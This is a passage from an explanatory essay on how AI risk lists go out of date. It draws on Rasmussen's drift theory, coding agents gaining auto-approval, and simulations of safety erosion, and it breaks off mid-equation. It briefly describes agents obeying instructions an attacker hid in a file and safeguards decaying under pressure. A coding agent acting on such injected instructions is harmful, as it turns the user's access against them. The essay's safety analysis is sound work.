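# Migration toward the boundary of safe operation and why AI risk lists may go out of date

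## What AI risk lists are and why they might go out of date

An AI risk list is a written set of hazards or dangerous capabilities that a developer or regulator commits to assess, often with thresholds and required safeguards. One example is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, partly to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. It covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model.

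An AI risk list covers the systems its writers know about when they write it. Those systems then change, and so do the jobs people give them. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) argued that organisations under pressure to save money and effort migrate, through many reasonable local decisions, toward the point where accidents happen. He was writing about industrial accidents, and it is an open question whether the same process acts on AI and whether it makes risk lists go out of date between reviews.

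### From suggesting code to running it

Coding assistants show how this could happen. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hazards of Codex, a language model OpenAI built to write computer code. Khlaaf and colleagues assumed that people would use the model through a programming interface or through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. The paper that introduced Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), had also limited its hazard analysis to uses in which the model generates something. So the technical hazards that Khlaaf and colleagues describe mostly come from bad suggestions. The model proposes insecure code or copies a bug from the programmer's own file. Programmers come to trust the model and stop checking its suggestions, which they call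 "falling asleep at the wheel." In each case, a person has to accept the code before it can do damage.

By 2025, Copilot had an agent mode that could read a project's files, edit them, run commands and tests, and correct its own errors in a loop until it finished the task (Nikolic, 2025). GitHub (2025) then began offering this mode to every user of Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. At that stage the agent still proposed its commands and asked the user to execute them. A year later, GitHub (2026) was advertising that users could type "/autoApprove" or "/yolo" into the chat box to approve everything in advance. It suggested pairing this with a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach. Some assistants can now also merge code, which adds a finished change to the project's main copy. According to Noqta's *AI Now Reviews and Merges Your Pull Requests*, a company blog post, Anthropic's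 Claude Code can do so without further input once the automated checks pass.

The models improved over this period, so this history is not a controlled experiment. But part of it comes close, because in 2025 GitHub used the same base model for paying customers, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in code completion, chat and agent mode. A bad answer in chat wasted some of the user's time, while a bad command in agent mode could delete the user's files.

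The difference was the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with (some researchers call it a harness). GPT-4o is also the core of a general-purpose system, which people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. Users extend the system themselves through agent mode, which supports a standard for connecting outside tools that GitHub compares to a USB port. No developer can list in advance everything that people will connect.

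People who maintain a risk list can respond to such changes with fixed reviews, held on set dates such as once a year, or triggered reviews, which follow an event such as a new model, a gain in capability or an incident. OpenAI commits to both, assessing its framework at least every twelve months and running extra checks when it has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

### Three ways a list goes stale

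How much a change of scaffolding matters to a list depends on how the list defines a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and observes that work on frontier AI concentrates on the systems' capabilities. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, prefers a stricter definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. On that definition, an engineer can create a hazard by connecting the model to something, without changing the model itself.

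Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. A model developer is in a similar position with tools that its customers install.

With this in mind, it is possible to separate three faults that all go by the name of "out of date".

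**A hazard is missing.** Once an agent can run commands and call outside services, its main risks come from its permissions, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of AI coding tools. A permission that is simply on or off does not distinguish a request from the developer from an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file. An agent with access to a company's cloud storage may therefore use that access on a stranger's behalf. An assistant that only suggests text cannot do this by itself, and Khlaaf and colleagues do not include it among their most pressing hazards. (They printed a selection, for lack of space.)

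But developers sometimes leave a risk off a list on purpose. OpenAI removed persuasion from an earlier list in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* because it planned to handle the problem through other policies. Its current framework also focuses on severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A coding agent that wipes one firm's database would normally cause far less harm than that. The coding case therefore illustrates how a list can stop matching the system it covers, but does not by itself show a gap in OpenAI's current list.

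**A listed hazard's risk grade can go out of date.** Khlaaf and colleagues graded each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They graded the use of Codex to help build a weapons system 1E, because Codex at the time could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. Under their rules, a 1E risk is acceptable after a management review. If a better model raises the probability by one grade, to 1D, senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk. If it rises another grade, to 1C, operations must stop. The required response changes even though the description of the hazard stays the same. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and they called for continuous evaluation.

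The dividing line can also go out of date. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons concerns how much a model helps a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the line from rising as each generation of models becomes normal. But the comparison gradually becomes a worse measure of what one more model adds to what people already have.

**The list is right, but the operating conditions it assumed no longer hold.** Suppose a developer lists destructive commands as a risk and rates it low because a person approves each command. The rating is correct until users switch on automatic approval. Even users who keep the approval prompts may have less protection than they think, because a command or file can change between approval and execution, according to the survey of coding tools. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci,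 Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) treats the general problem, safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy, as a hazard in its own right.

This last fault is probably the hardest to find, because finding it requires looking at how people work, not just rereading the list. OpenAI makes some provision for it by recording, when it accepts a risk, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. But at its six-monthly check, OpenAI sees no need to update its report on a model whose capabilities have not materially changed, and users can give an assistant new permissions without changing the underlying model. OpenAI would have to catch those permissions through a separate commitment, which covers uses and integrations that materially increase risk.

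### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting lists to go stale runs as follows.

1. Pressure to cut costs and save time acts on the companies that build AI systems and on the people who use them.
2. Under that pressure, practice moves toward the boundary of safe operation, the limit beyond which it can lead to an accident.
3. Wider use and new scaffolding also move the boundary, or create hazards that did not exist before.
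4. These changes happen faster than people review the lists.
5. Fixed review therefore leaves some hazards uncovered.

Drift toward a known boundary does not by itself make a risk list incomplete, but a change in the boundary can. Suppose a programmer who used to read every suggestion from her AI assistant closely now skims them. She has drifted toward a boundary that Khlaaf and colleagues described in 2022. Her skimming may undermine an assumption behind someone's risk rating, but the list is not missing a hazard. If she then gives the assistant a terminal and her passwords, she is closer to an accident even though she skims no more than before, and the original list may not include that kind of accident.

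This matters because the best-known evidence is about drift. Rasmussen cites court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and reads them as cases of organisations migrating toward an accident under pressure to be cost-effective. But people already knew that a ferry could capsize, and didn't need a new hazard list to tell them. Someone could therefore accept Rasmussen's account of those accidents and still doubt that AI risk lists are missing anything.

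Each step therefore needs its own evidence. The most direct evidence of pressure comes from observing AI in use. When GitHub (2026) announced a desktop app for directing several agents at once, it complained that developers spend too much time reviewing code that agents wrote. GitHub was selling a remedy, so this is weak evidence of the problem's size, but it suggests that the company expects customers to want less reviewing. Records of what users approve, and how often they check it first, would be better evidence.

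Accident investigations provide some evidence on whether such pressure moves practice toward the boundary, but this evidence is limited because investigators study organisations that had accidents and seldom those that drifted and then recovered. Simulations can help to show that drift follows from certain assumptions about how people respond to pressure, but not that those assumptions are true of a software company.

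The natural way to test whether scaffolding moves the boundary is to hold the model fixed and vary the tools. OpenAI already acts as though it does. Because scaffolding keeps improving, the company treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. This is a judgement by people who see the systems up close, not a measurement. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) similarly claimed that sources of hazard in industry and the means of controlling them were changing too often for managers to rely on the lessons of past accidents.

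To test the claim about speed, we need to know when a product changed, when the hazard became real, and when the list's maintainers recognised it. The time between the last two is the recognition lag. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules. AI companies can revise their own documents far more quickly, so his figure should not be applied to them. In the Copilot case, a little over a year passed between the preview of agent mode and the advertisement of one-line automatic approval, roughly one annual review cycle. Copilot is only one product, though, and its part of the industry moves unusually fast.

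In a systems-safety analysis of AI developers, Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They found two ways its safeguards could become mismatched. Several controls could loosen gradually under the same pressures, or a model upgrade could suddenly leave the monitoring tuned to the old model. They worked from public documents and did not confirm that either happens in practice.

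Even if the first four steps hold, the conclusion applies only to fixed review and might not hold for a list with good review triggers. A model upgrade shifts the hazard suddenly, on a date that can trigger a reassessment, but a slow rise in the share of commands that nobody reads has no such date. To detect gradual changes like this, Dobbe, following Leveson, recommends leading indicators, which are measurements that warn before an accident that an assumption safety depends on is failing. Without them, triggered reviews will tend to catch new models but miss gradual changes in how people use them.

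## Rasmussen's theory of migration toward the boundary

The idea that pressure pushes working practice toward accidents comes mainly from Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for several decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His group started out designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. When they checked their designs against accident records, they realised they also had to study the people operating the plants. This led them to study the managers who set the operators' working conditions, and eventually the laws meant to influence those managers. By 1997, he had decided that studying each of these levels separately could not explain how risk was managed across the whole system.

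Rasmussen was particularly dissatisfied with "human error" as an explanation for accidents. Accident reviews often name it as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases. But workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, because the people who write them cannot foresee everything else that will be going on at the time. (Civil servants can stage a strike by obeying all their rules.) An investigator can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule before an accident, even though that person may just have been doing the job in the usual way. Rasmussen wanted to explain how the usual way of working develops.

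### The three boundaries

Rasmussen presents his theory as a diagram, without equations. Each point in the diagram is a possible way of doing a job, and the space of points has three edges. Past the first, the work costs so much that the company fails, and past the second, it requires more than the staff will accept. The third edge is the boundary of safe operation. Within these edges, people have a good deal of freedom in how they work because no set of instructions covers every detail.

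People use this freedom to try things out. Conditions change from day to day, so methods change too, and Rasmussen compares these small variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give the otherwise random variations a direction. Workers notice which ones take less effort, and managers encourage the ones that cost less. Rasmussen calls these pressures gradients. The effort gradient pushes practice away from the workload edge, and the cost gradient pushes it away from economic failure. Together they push it toward the boundary of safe operation.

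Suppose a maintenance crew at a chemical plant has to test ten valves every week. In busy weeks they test only seven or eight, and nothing bad happens. Over time they learn which valves are awkward to reach and almost never stick, and they start leaving those for later. Their manager sees that overtime has fallen and plans next year's staffing around the lower figure. Nobody has decided to make the plant less safe, but going back to ten valves a week would now take extra money and work.

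The diagram also has a second line, some way inside the boundary of safe operation, which marks where people perceive the boundary to be. The gap between the two lines is a margin for error. Safety campaigns help preserve this margin by creating a "counter gradient" that opposes the pressure to save money. The campaigns have to be continuous because that pressure never stops. Rasmussen thought industry had already gained most of what it could from general appeals to safety culture.

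Rasmussen also doubted that adding more safety margin would help much, because people tend to use it up. He cited studies in which road users adapted to anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths in ways that offset the expected gain in safety. If a new device also makes loss of control more abrupt, people may end up less safe than without it.

Rasmussen's theory supports the second step of the argument about risk lists, that practice under pressure moves toward the boundary. He wrote that this migration was "very likely", but his theory doesn't specify how fast it happens. His diagram has no units, so a manager can't use it to work out how far a workplace is from an accident or how long it will take to get there. Simulations can produce a speed, but only with extra assumptions.

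### Why layered defences hide their own decay

Rasmussen explains why people often don't notice that their workplace is moving toward an accident. His explanation starts from defence in depth, the practice of protecting a hazardous system with several safeguards so that any one of them can fail without causing a disaster. When someone bypasses one safeguard, the others still work, so that person sees no sign that anything has changed.

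Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has three independent safeguards, and each fails on one in a hundred of the occasions when the plant needs it. All three will fail together on one occasion in a million. If the staff neglect one safeguard until it no longer works, that rate rises a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand. But if the plant needs its safeguards ten times a year, it will still probably run for decades without an accident, and its safety record will look as good as it did before.

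The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but cost pressure undermines this assumption because it affects everyone who maintains them. The valve crew may skip tests because the plant has an alarm, while the alarm technicians put off repairs because the plant has valves. Whether one group's behaviour is safe depends on what the other group has done, and people in different departments usually can't see this. Rasmussen interpreted the Zeebrugge ferry accident this way, and concluded that removing the particular mistake that triggers an accident achieves little, since some other ordinary variation would probably have triggered it later.

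A company that uses an AI coding agent could get into the same position. It might rely on an approval prompt, a sandbox, automated tests and a human reviewer. A programmer might reasonably turn on automatic approval because the sandbox will contain any damage, and a colleague might reasonably give the sandbox access to more files because a person approves each command. If both do this, the company loses most of the protection each was counting on. It may still see no failures for months, and a risk list that names all four safeguards would still look complete.

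### Operating near the margin

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the model to hospitals and examined more closely how organisations decide what is safe enough. Nobody knows exactly where the boundary of safe operation lies, and only accidents reveal it unambiguously. Organisations therefore settle on a working limit some distance inside it, which Cook and Rasmussen call the marginal boundary. Deliberately crossing this limit violates the organisation's norms. People who cross it by accident hurry back and often describe the episode as a near miss.

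The working limit moves, though. After a painful and well-publicised accident, organisations usually pull it inward in a single step. During long quiet periods, people test it by going slightly past it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". When no accident follows, they gradually come to treat the exception as normal, and the limit moves outward. An organisation can therefore stay within its own limit and still get closer to an accident.

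How far practice can move at once also matters. The title *Going solid* is nuclear power slang for a boiler that has filled completely with liquid water, which makes it behave quite differently and become hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen argue that something similar happens to a hospital when every bed is full. In one case, a surgical team could not move patient A to the recovery room because it was full. Patient B, who was in the recovery room, was waiting for a bed in intensive care. Patient C had that bed but was well enough for an ordinary ward, where patient D was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The next step in A's care therefore depended on when D's relative arrived. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks.

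When a relative is late to take a patient home, the delay is a small problem for one ward if the hospital has spare beds, but it spreads to every other unit if the hospital is full. The operating point of a full hospital therefore moves further and more suddenly. If years without an accident have already let the working limit gradually move outward, one of these movements may take the hospital past the boundary of safe operation. Gradual drift and a sudden change can thus combine to cause an accident that neither would have caused alone.

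A threshold in an AI risk list is a marginal boundary that someone has written down, which makes it harder for people to move it without noticing. But a developer that relaxes a threshold after two years without accidents might have learned that the original was too cautious, or might be flirting with the margin. The lack of accidents is consistent with both. To tell them apart, the developer would need evidence about where its operating point is. Cook and Rasmussen complained that there was little or no work of this kind in healthcare.

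### Slow rules and fast technology

Rasmussen also thought that different levels of society respond to change at different speeds. Technology changes fastest where people use it. Management structures change more slowly, and legislation and regulation take longer still.

Rasmussen's figure of six to ten years for American rule-making applied to prescriptive rules, which tell employers in detail what to do. American regulators partly avoided this delay with a "general duty clause", which requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Regulators don't have to rewrite the clause for every new machine, because employers work out the details. Rasmussen saw an advantage in having people who know the local conditions write the details, but he questioned whether they would understand every hazard. Others worried that the clause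 was too loose to enforce, and governments typically responded by requiring companies to document how they were complying.

OpenAI's framework resembles what a similar arrangement would produce, since the company writes the details itself. This removes much of the delay in writing rules, but not the delay in recognising hazards. The general duty clause covers "recognised" hazards, and an employer can't act on a hazard that nobody has recognised yet. Neither can an AI developer, however quickly it can edit its own documents.

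Rasmussen's paper also distinguishes between two kinds of control, and this distinction applies directly to lists. In open-loop control, a planner works out in advance what to do and then does it. In closed-loop control, the controller keeps measuring the result and correcting for it. Rasmussen and Svedung illustrate the difference with artillery. A gunner firing an ordinary shell has to estimate the distance, the wind and the target's movement beforehand, and any change after firing makes the shell miss. A homing missile tracks its target and adjusts its course, so nobody has to predict how the target will move.

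Rasmussen's business example of open-loop control closely resembles an annual review. Managers forecast from last year's results, draw up plans and budgets, correct departures from the plan during the year, and revise the planning model at the end. He says this can cope with disturbances only if the planners predicted them and included them in the model. The year-end revision provides some feedback, but the model won't reflect an unexpected event in February until then. A risk list updated only at fixed reviews has the same weakness. A developer can carefully check its models against every item and still miss a new hazard until the next review, because the hazard isn't on the list.

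Triggered reviews provide feedback, but only on what the triggers measure. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A trigger tied to model releases therefore does not detect when customers gradually stop reading what they approve.

Feedback also has limits. The homing missile hits a dodging target only if the target stays within range and does not outrun or outmanoeuvre it. Rasmussen and Svedung therefore say that a closed-loop system can do without information about disturbances only while it operates inside its "design envelope", the range of conditions its designers built it for.

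### Three strategies for managing hazards

Rasmussen observed that industries had developed three strategies for managing hazards, depending on how often accidents happen and how bad they are. (Societies seem to accept frequent accidents only when each one is small.)

Building sites and similar workplaces have many minor accidents, so safety officers can count the injuries, look for patterns and adjust. Rasmussen calls this the empirical strategy. Hotel fires, plane crashes and train collisions are rarer and worse. Investigators study the latest major accident and engineers improve the design in response, which he calls the evolutionary strategy. Nobody is willing to wait for a nuclear accident to learn from, so engineers use the analytical strategy for nuclear power. They predict how an accident could unfold, build several independent defences against it, and calculate the chance that all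 of them fail together.

An AI risk list such as OpenAI's mostly relies on the analytical strategy, because it concerns severe harms and sets thresholds before any of them has happened. But Rasmussen attached conditions to this strategy: the hazard must be well defined, the structure of the system must limit how an accident can develop, and engineers must be able to check, during normal operation, how often each defence fails. A nuclear plant meets these conditions fairly well because its pipes, valves and barriers constrain where the energy can go, whereas a general-purpose AI system that strangers can connect to anything meets them badly.

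Risk is difficult to predict even in industries that suit prediction. Rasmussen and Svedung describe a test in which several European institutes independently carried out risk analyses. The results differed by orders of magnitude, largely because the institutes modelled human performance differently. An AI developer would also have to predict human performance, since the danger of a coding agent depends heavily on what people let it do.

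AI developers can learn from some accidents, as the airlines did. They do this when they review an incident, and they could use the empirical strategy for common, minor failures, such as deleted files, by counting them. But learning from accidents takes time. Rasmussen and Svedung argue that it had already become unacceptable in parts of the chemical industry, where a new process could go from an idea to large-scale production very quickly. AI developers face the same problem, and the worst harms need to be prevented before they happen even once. Fast change therefore pushes developers toward prediction, even though the flexibility of their products makes prediction less reliable.

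Rasmussen still wanted a classification of hazard sources, because he thought each kind needed its own form of control. In their 2000 book, Rasmussen and Svedung drafted one with four parts: who or what the hazard could harm, its physical source, the means of controlling it, and a short story giving the context. They expected to revise the categories as people used them. They scorned general programmes to improve safety culture that were not aimed at a particular hazard, and predicted that managers under competitive pressure would come to treat the warnings from such programmes as false alarms.

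Rasmussen most wanted people to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, make them visible to those who work near them, and give those workers a chance to practise coping with them. He thought this might even make work more efficient, since staying close to a known boundary can be safer than keeping a large margin that decays unpredictably. A risk list on a company's website at best identifies the boundaries. It gives a programmer no warning that the permission she is about to grant removes a safeguard on which the company's risk rating depends.

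Rasmussen also argued that once society has accepted a plant on the strength of a predictive analysis, the assumptions behind the analysis become the specification that managers have to monitor. If the engineers assumed monthly pump tests, someone has to check that they happen. He suggested collecting data on how people actually run and maintain the plant and feeding it into a "live" risk analysis. Applied to AI, this would mean measuring whether the practices behind each low risk rating, such as a person reading each command, continue. The list would then need a review whenever the measurements departed from the assumptions, even if no one had released a new model.

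### From aircraft maintenance to AI

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker called Rasmussen's idea "drift into failure". His paper *Why we need new accident models* applies it to Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. When the manufacturer launched the original version of the aircraft in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours, and it later rose to 1,000, 1,200 and 1,600. In 1996 it became eight months with no limit on flight hours, which for Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear lengthened too, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550.

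The valve crew skip some of their tests, but at Alaska Airlines the written standard itself drifted, through committees that included the manufacturers, the operators and the regulator. According to Dekker, each extension made sense locally and was only a small step from the previous norm, and nobody broke a rule by making it. The people responsible for the schedule reviewed it repeatedly, and their reviews moved it closer to an accident. So frequent review doesn't by itself keep a safety document up to date, because the result also depends on what information the reviewers have. The airline's technicians did not have to record the wear they measured, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in seeing the numbers.

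Dekker thinks this imbalance is typical. A company can see at once how much time and money it saves by extending an interval, but it can't easily see how much safety it has given up. If the plane lands safely, the decision looks like a good one. What counts as an incident shifts in the same way. Skipping a wear check at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 it was normal and permitted, so no mechanic would have reported it. Dekker concludes that in very safe systems, such as Western commercial aviation, accidents follow from normal work rather than from a series of incidents. If he is right, a review that is triggered only by an incident report may never start.

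The crash shows that a standard can drift even in an industry with far more regulation than AI has. We can't tell from this one case how common such drift is, because Dekker chose it knowing how it ended.

Nancy Leveson treated drift as a problem of control. As Dekker summarises her work, each level of an organisation constrains the level below it, and to do so it needs an accurate model of what it controls and feedback on whether its control is working. Safety erodes when the model no longer matches reality or the feedback stops arriving. An AI risk list is part of such a model, because it records what the people in charge believe the system can do and how they believe others use it.

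Dobbe brought the idea to AI in 2022 by applying seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. The sixth is that systems tend to migrate toward states of higher risk, and that people can predict this migration and either prevent it through design or detect it with leading indicators. This claim is stronger than Rasmussen's "very likely", and also more optimistic, because it implies that organisations can manage drift. Dobbe recommends getting feedback from audits, investigations of accidents and anomalies, and systems for reporting problems. He wants organisations to use this feedback both to check compliance with the hazard analysis and to update it.

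Reports of ordinary problems are probably still very useful to the makers of AI agents, despite Dekker's doubts about incident reports. Dekker was writing about industries that had already dealt with most of their obvious failures, which the makers of AI agents have not done.

Dobbe's clearest example of drift with AI is the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. American investigators named her behaviour as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and lacking measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Watching a car drive itself for hours is tiring and nearly always unnecessary, so the effort gradient was steep. The case is good evidence that the second step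 of the argument can apply to AI, but weaker evidence that lists go out of date, because engineers already knew that people stop paying attention to reliable machines.

### When the boundary itself moves

Dobbe warns that applying these methods to AI in a straightforward way would be naive because AI systems are so flexible. This flexibility is a serious problem because Rasmussen wrote about physical processes, and physics largely determines where their boundaries lie. For example, the pressure at which a boiler bursts doesn't change when its operators work faster. In Rasmussen's diagram, practice moves while the boundary of safe operation mostly stays still.

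With AI, a new model or new scaffolding can move the boundary of safe operation even when people keep working the same way, as it did for the programmer who gave her assistant a terminal and her passwords. Dobbe, again following Leveson, describes a "curse of flexibility" in software. Designers don't face the physical limits that constrain a machine, so they keep adding functions until the system is too complex for people to understand.

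The contrast is not absolute, because even in Rasmussen's account the boundary for one worker depends on whether other people have kept up their safeguards. He also blamed shipping accidents partly on yards and designers who relied on established practice while technology was changing quickly. Cook and Rasmussen also discussed technology intended to move the boundary. Supporters of new hospital computer systems expected them to push it outward and leave more room for error. Cook and Rasmussen warned that staff might use up the extra room through marginal creep, and that computers could cause larger swings in working practice by linking departments more tightly.

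Both warnings seem relevant to AI. A better model might make fewer dangerous mistakes, which moves the boundary outward, but its users might respond by checking less. Safety could improve or worsen overall, and Rasmussen's theory doesn't predict which. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't count a better model as a lasting gain in safety without looking at how users change their behavior.

Later safety researchers have also treated the boundary as movable. According to *Transgressing the boundaries*, a blog post comparing Rasmussen with the safety researcher David Woods, Woods thinks of an envelope with several boundaries, and crossing any of them can lead to an accident. His recent work is about how a system can extend its envelope as it nears the edge. In Woods's work, systems do this to cope with surprises, whereas users who add tools to an AI agent can move a boundary without meaning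 to.

A moving boundary also weakens Rasmussen's preferred remedy. Rasmussen and Svedung proposed measuring safety as the margin between actual operations and the design envelope, and they said this was realistic only if the designers had defined the boundaries adequately. Measuring how often a programmer reads commands would detect that she was growing careless, but not that she had given her assistant the passwords. Detecting both would require monitoring what the assistant can access as well as how people supervise it.

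Rasmussen's approach is also difficult to apply to general-purpose systems. He insisted that researchers study the control of one type of hazard at a time, following it from the physical process up through the staff and managers to the regulator. A chemical plant has a definite process at the bottom of this chain, but a general-purpose model has a different one for every use, and the developer may have no contact with most of the people involved. Dividing a list into areas such as cyber attacks and biological weapons helps, but even one area, such as cyber attacks, covers many settings with different safeguards.

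The construction site may therefore be a better comparison for AI agents than the nuclear plant. Rasmussen and Svedung accepted that no central office could predict a construction site's hazards, because the hazards depend on what is there that day. They pointed to workers in Japan who hold "tool-box meetings" before they start, to work out together what could go wrong. People could do something similar when they connect an AI agent to a new tool. They would still need the developer to tell them about hazards they couldn't discover themselves, much as construction workers need to know the basic physics of what they are handling.

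## Simulations of drift and ageing safety standards

To simulate Rasmussen's diagram, a researcher has to assign a number to every pressure and delay. Safety researchers often do this with system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that build up or drain away over time, such as trust or experience, and the feedback loops that connect them. A balancing loop pushes a quantity back toward where it was, as a thermostat does with room temperature, while a reinforcing loop pushes it further in the direction it was already moving.

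### Rasmussen's diagram as a simulation

In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears (2021) built a system dynamics model of the diagram. They reduced the diagram to a single vertical scale, on which a higher operating point means safer but less efficient work. An efficiency boundary at the top combines the cost and workload edges of the original. The boundary of safe operation is at the bottom, and the marginal boundary, which is the organisation's own working limit, is slightly above it.

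In this model, pressure for efficiency pushes the operating point down, and pressure for safety pushes it up. The marginal boundary and the efficiency boundary also move, as Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, which extends the model to shipping. If the boundaries were fixed, the two pressures would roughly balance and the operating point would fluctuate around one level.

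If a ship's crew briefly works below the marginal boundary and has no accident, the company may lower the boundary, as Cook and Rasmussen described. The operating point is then further from the boundary than before, so the pressure for safety weakens and the operating point sinks. Managers also come to expect the savings, which strengthens the pressure for efficiency. Both effects are reinforcing loops that push the operating point down. An organisation in the model therefore ends up "flirting with the margin" when pressure for efficiency continues through a long period without accidents.

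Morrison and Wears reported that their simulations, run in a variety of scenarios, reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described. This is a useful check on his logic, but it is not independent evidence that real organisations drift, because the modellers built the pressures and the movable boundaries into the model.

Nizar and colleagues used their version to test a remedy. They treated workload separately from cost, because shipping companies can save money in ways that overload the crew. For example, some ships sail without a third mate, so the remaining officers work longer hours, rest less and take shortcuts, often without telling the managers on shore. In one scenario, the managers respond only to the problems they can see. In the other, they know what the crew is actually doing and take it into account.

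The researchers ran each scenario 100 times over several periods. Over ten simulated years, the company with poorly informed managers averaged 8.6 accidents, while the one with well-informed managers averaged 5.0. Across all periods, better information reduced accidents by 35–42%.

The simulated company seems to do most of its drifting within about a year and then stay close to the boundary. When poorly informed, it averaged 0.40 accidents in a one-year run but 3.12 in a four-year run, which implies about 0.9 a year after the first year. Longer runs imply nearly the same rate. Better information lowers the later rate to a little over 0.5 a year, which is a large improvement but does not stop accidents.

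The simulations do not predict how long a real shipping company would take to drift. Nizar and colleagues chose their values from theory and assumption, and their scale has no physical unit. They also assumed that managers who see a problem will act on it. Comparing the two scenarios is more informative than either accident rate, and it supports the case for watching how people use a system.

### Risk that rises while things go well

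In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) modelled a more detailed case, NASA's space shuttle programme. Writing after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, they tried to describe how safety at the agency had eroded. In their account, meeting launch targets raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch. At the same time, budget cuts reduced the safety effort. Success at fixing problems reduced it too, by making people more complacent.

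Cuts like these usually take years to lead to an accident. Until then they appear harmless, so managers find it easier to make more. When Dulac and colleagues simulated this, risk rose and fell in cycles, and it increased gradually and undetected while the programme looked safe. They concluded that NASA should examine safety carefully when the programme seemed highly successful. A review that begins only after an incident leaves that successful period unexamined.

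In a larger version of the model, giving more of NASA's work to contractors made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee the work and fit it together safely. Beyond that point, risk rose substantially. A gradual change in practice can therefore cause a step change in hazard, even without new technology. A software team that hands a little more work to AI agents each month might reach a similar point when its members can no longer follow what the agents are doing, but the NASA model doesn't show where that point is.

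Dulac and colleagues also used simulation in a way that depends less on accurate forecasts. NASA was introducing an independent technical authority, a body meant to keep safety decisions separate from launch pressure. Their hazard analysis of this plan produced 250 risks, most of which seemed important. This was too many to assess, so they sorted the risks by urgency and used the simulation to choose leading indicators, the risks that would give the earliest warning of increasing danger. The people who maintain AI risk lists have a similar problem, since they can't monitor every assumption behind every rating.

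### When the standards themselves age

The simulations above mostly concern people who move away from safe practice, but people can also keep following a rule after it has stopped working. *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) includes this possibility in a general model of organisational safety by separating adherence to the rules from their effectiveness. Even with 100% adherence, an organisation can still have accidents if its rules are flawed.

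After something goes wrong, a manager can enforce the existing rules more strictly, which organisational theorists call single-loop learning. Or she can ask why people weren't following the rules and whether the rules would have helped, which is double-loop learning. Stricter enforcement often brings a quick improvement, which makes those questions seem less necessary. Lyneis and Madnick concluded from their simulations that relying too heavily on enforcement is dangerous. An AI developer would be making this mistake if it responded to every incident by telling users to read commands more carefully when the real problem was a hazard missing from its risk list.

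*The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (2024), published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, contains the simulation closest to the question of stale lists. It concerns companies that operate dangerous technology and the regulators who oversee them. The paper attributes disasters to excessive cooperation, which develops during everyday work when nothing seems to be going wrong. Many other explanations point to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

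The model covers the life of a technology such as a type of aircraft or a chemical plant. At first, failures are frequent, and engineers learn from them and improve the safety standards. As common failures become rarer, the regulator comes to trust the operator and allows it to keep less in reserve for emergencies. With fewer failures to prompt changes, the industry also revises its standards more slowly, even though the technology and its uses keep changing.

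*Supplement S1*, which documents the model in 30 equations and 43 parameters, gives the formula for this slowdown. The delay in updating the standards is 12 divided by the number of common failures per month, which is the time it takes for twelve failures to happen. At the starting values, a failure happens roughly every four months, so the delay is nearly four years. If failures fell to one a year, the delay would grow to twelve years.

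In the model, standards also lose safety value steadily as new components, new technologies and new ways of using the equipment appear. At the rate the modellers chose, a standard that nobody updated would lose almost 10% of its safety value each year. The industry could therefore have an excellent record on the failures it knows about while its standards protect it less and less against others.

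The model combines the standards with the operator's own practice in one equation:

G = S* − O × I/S*

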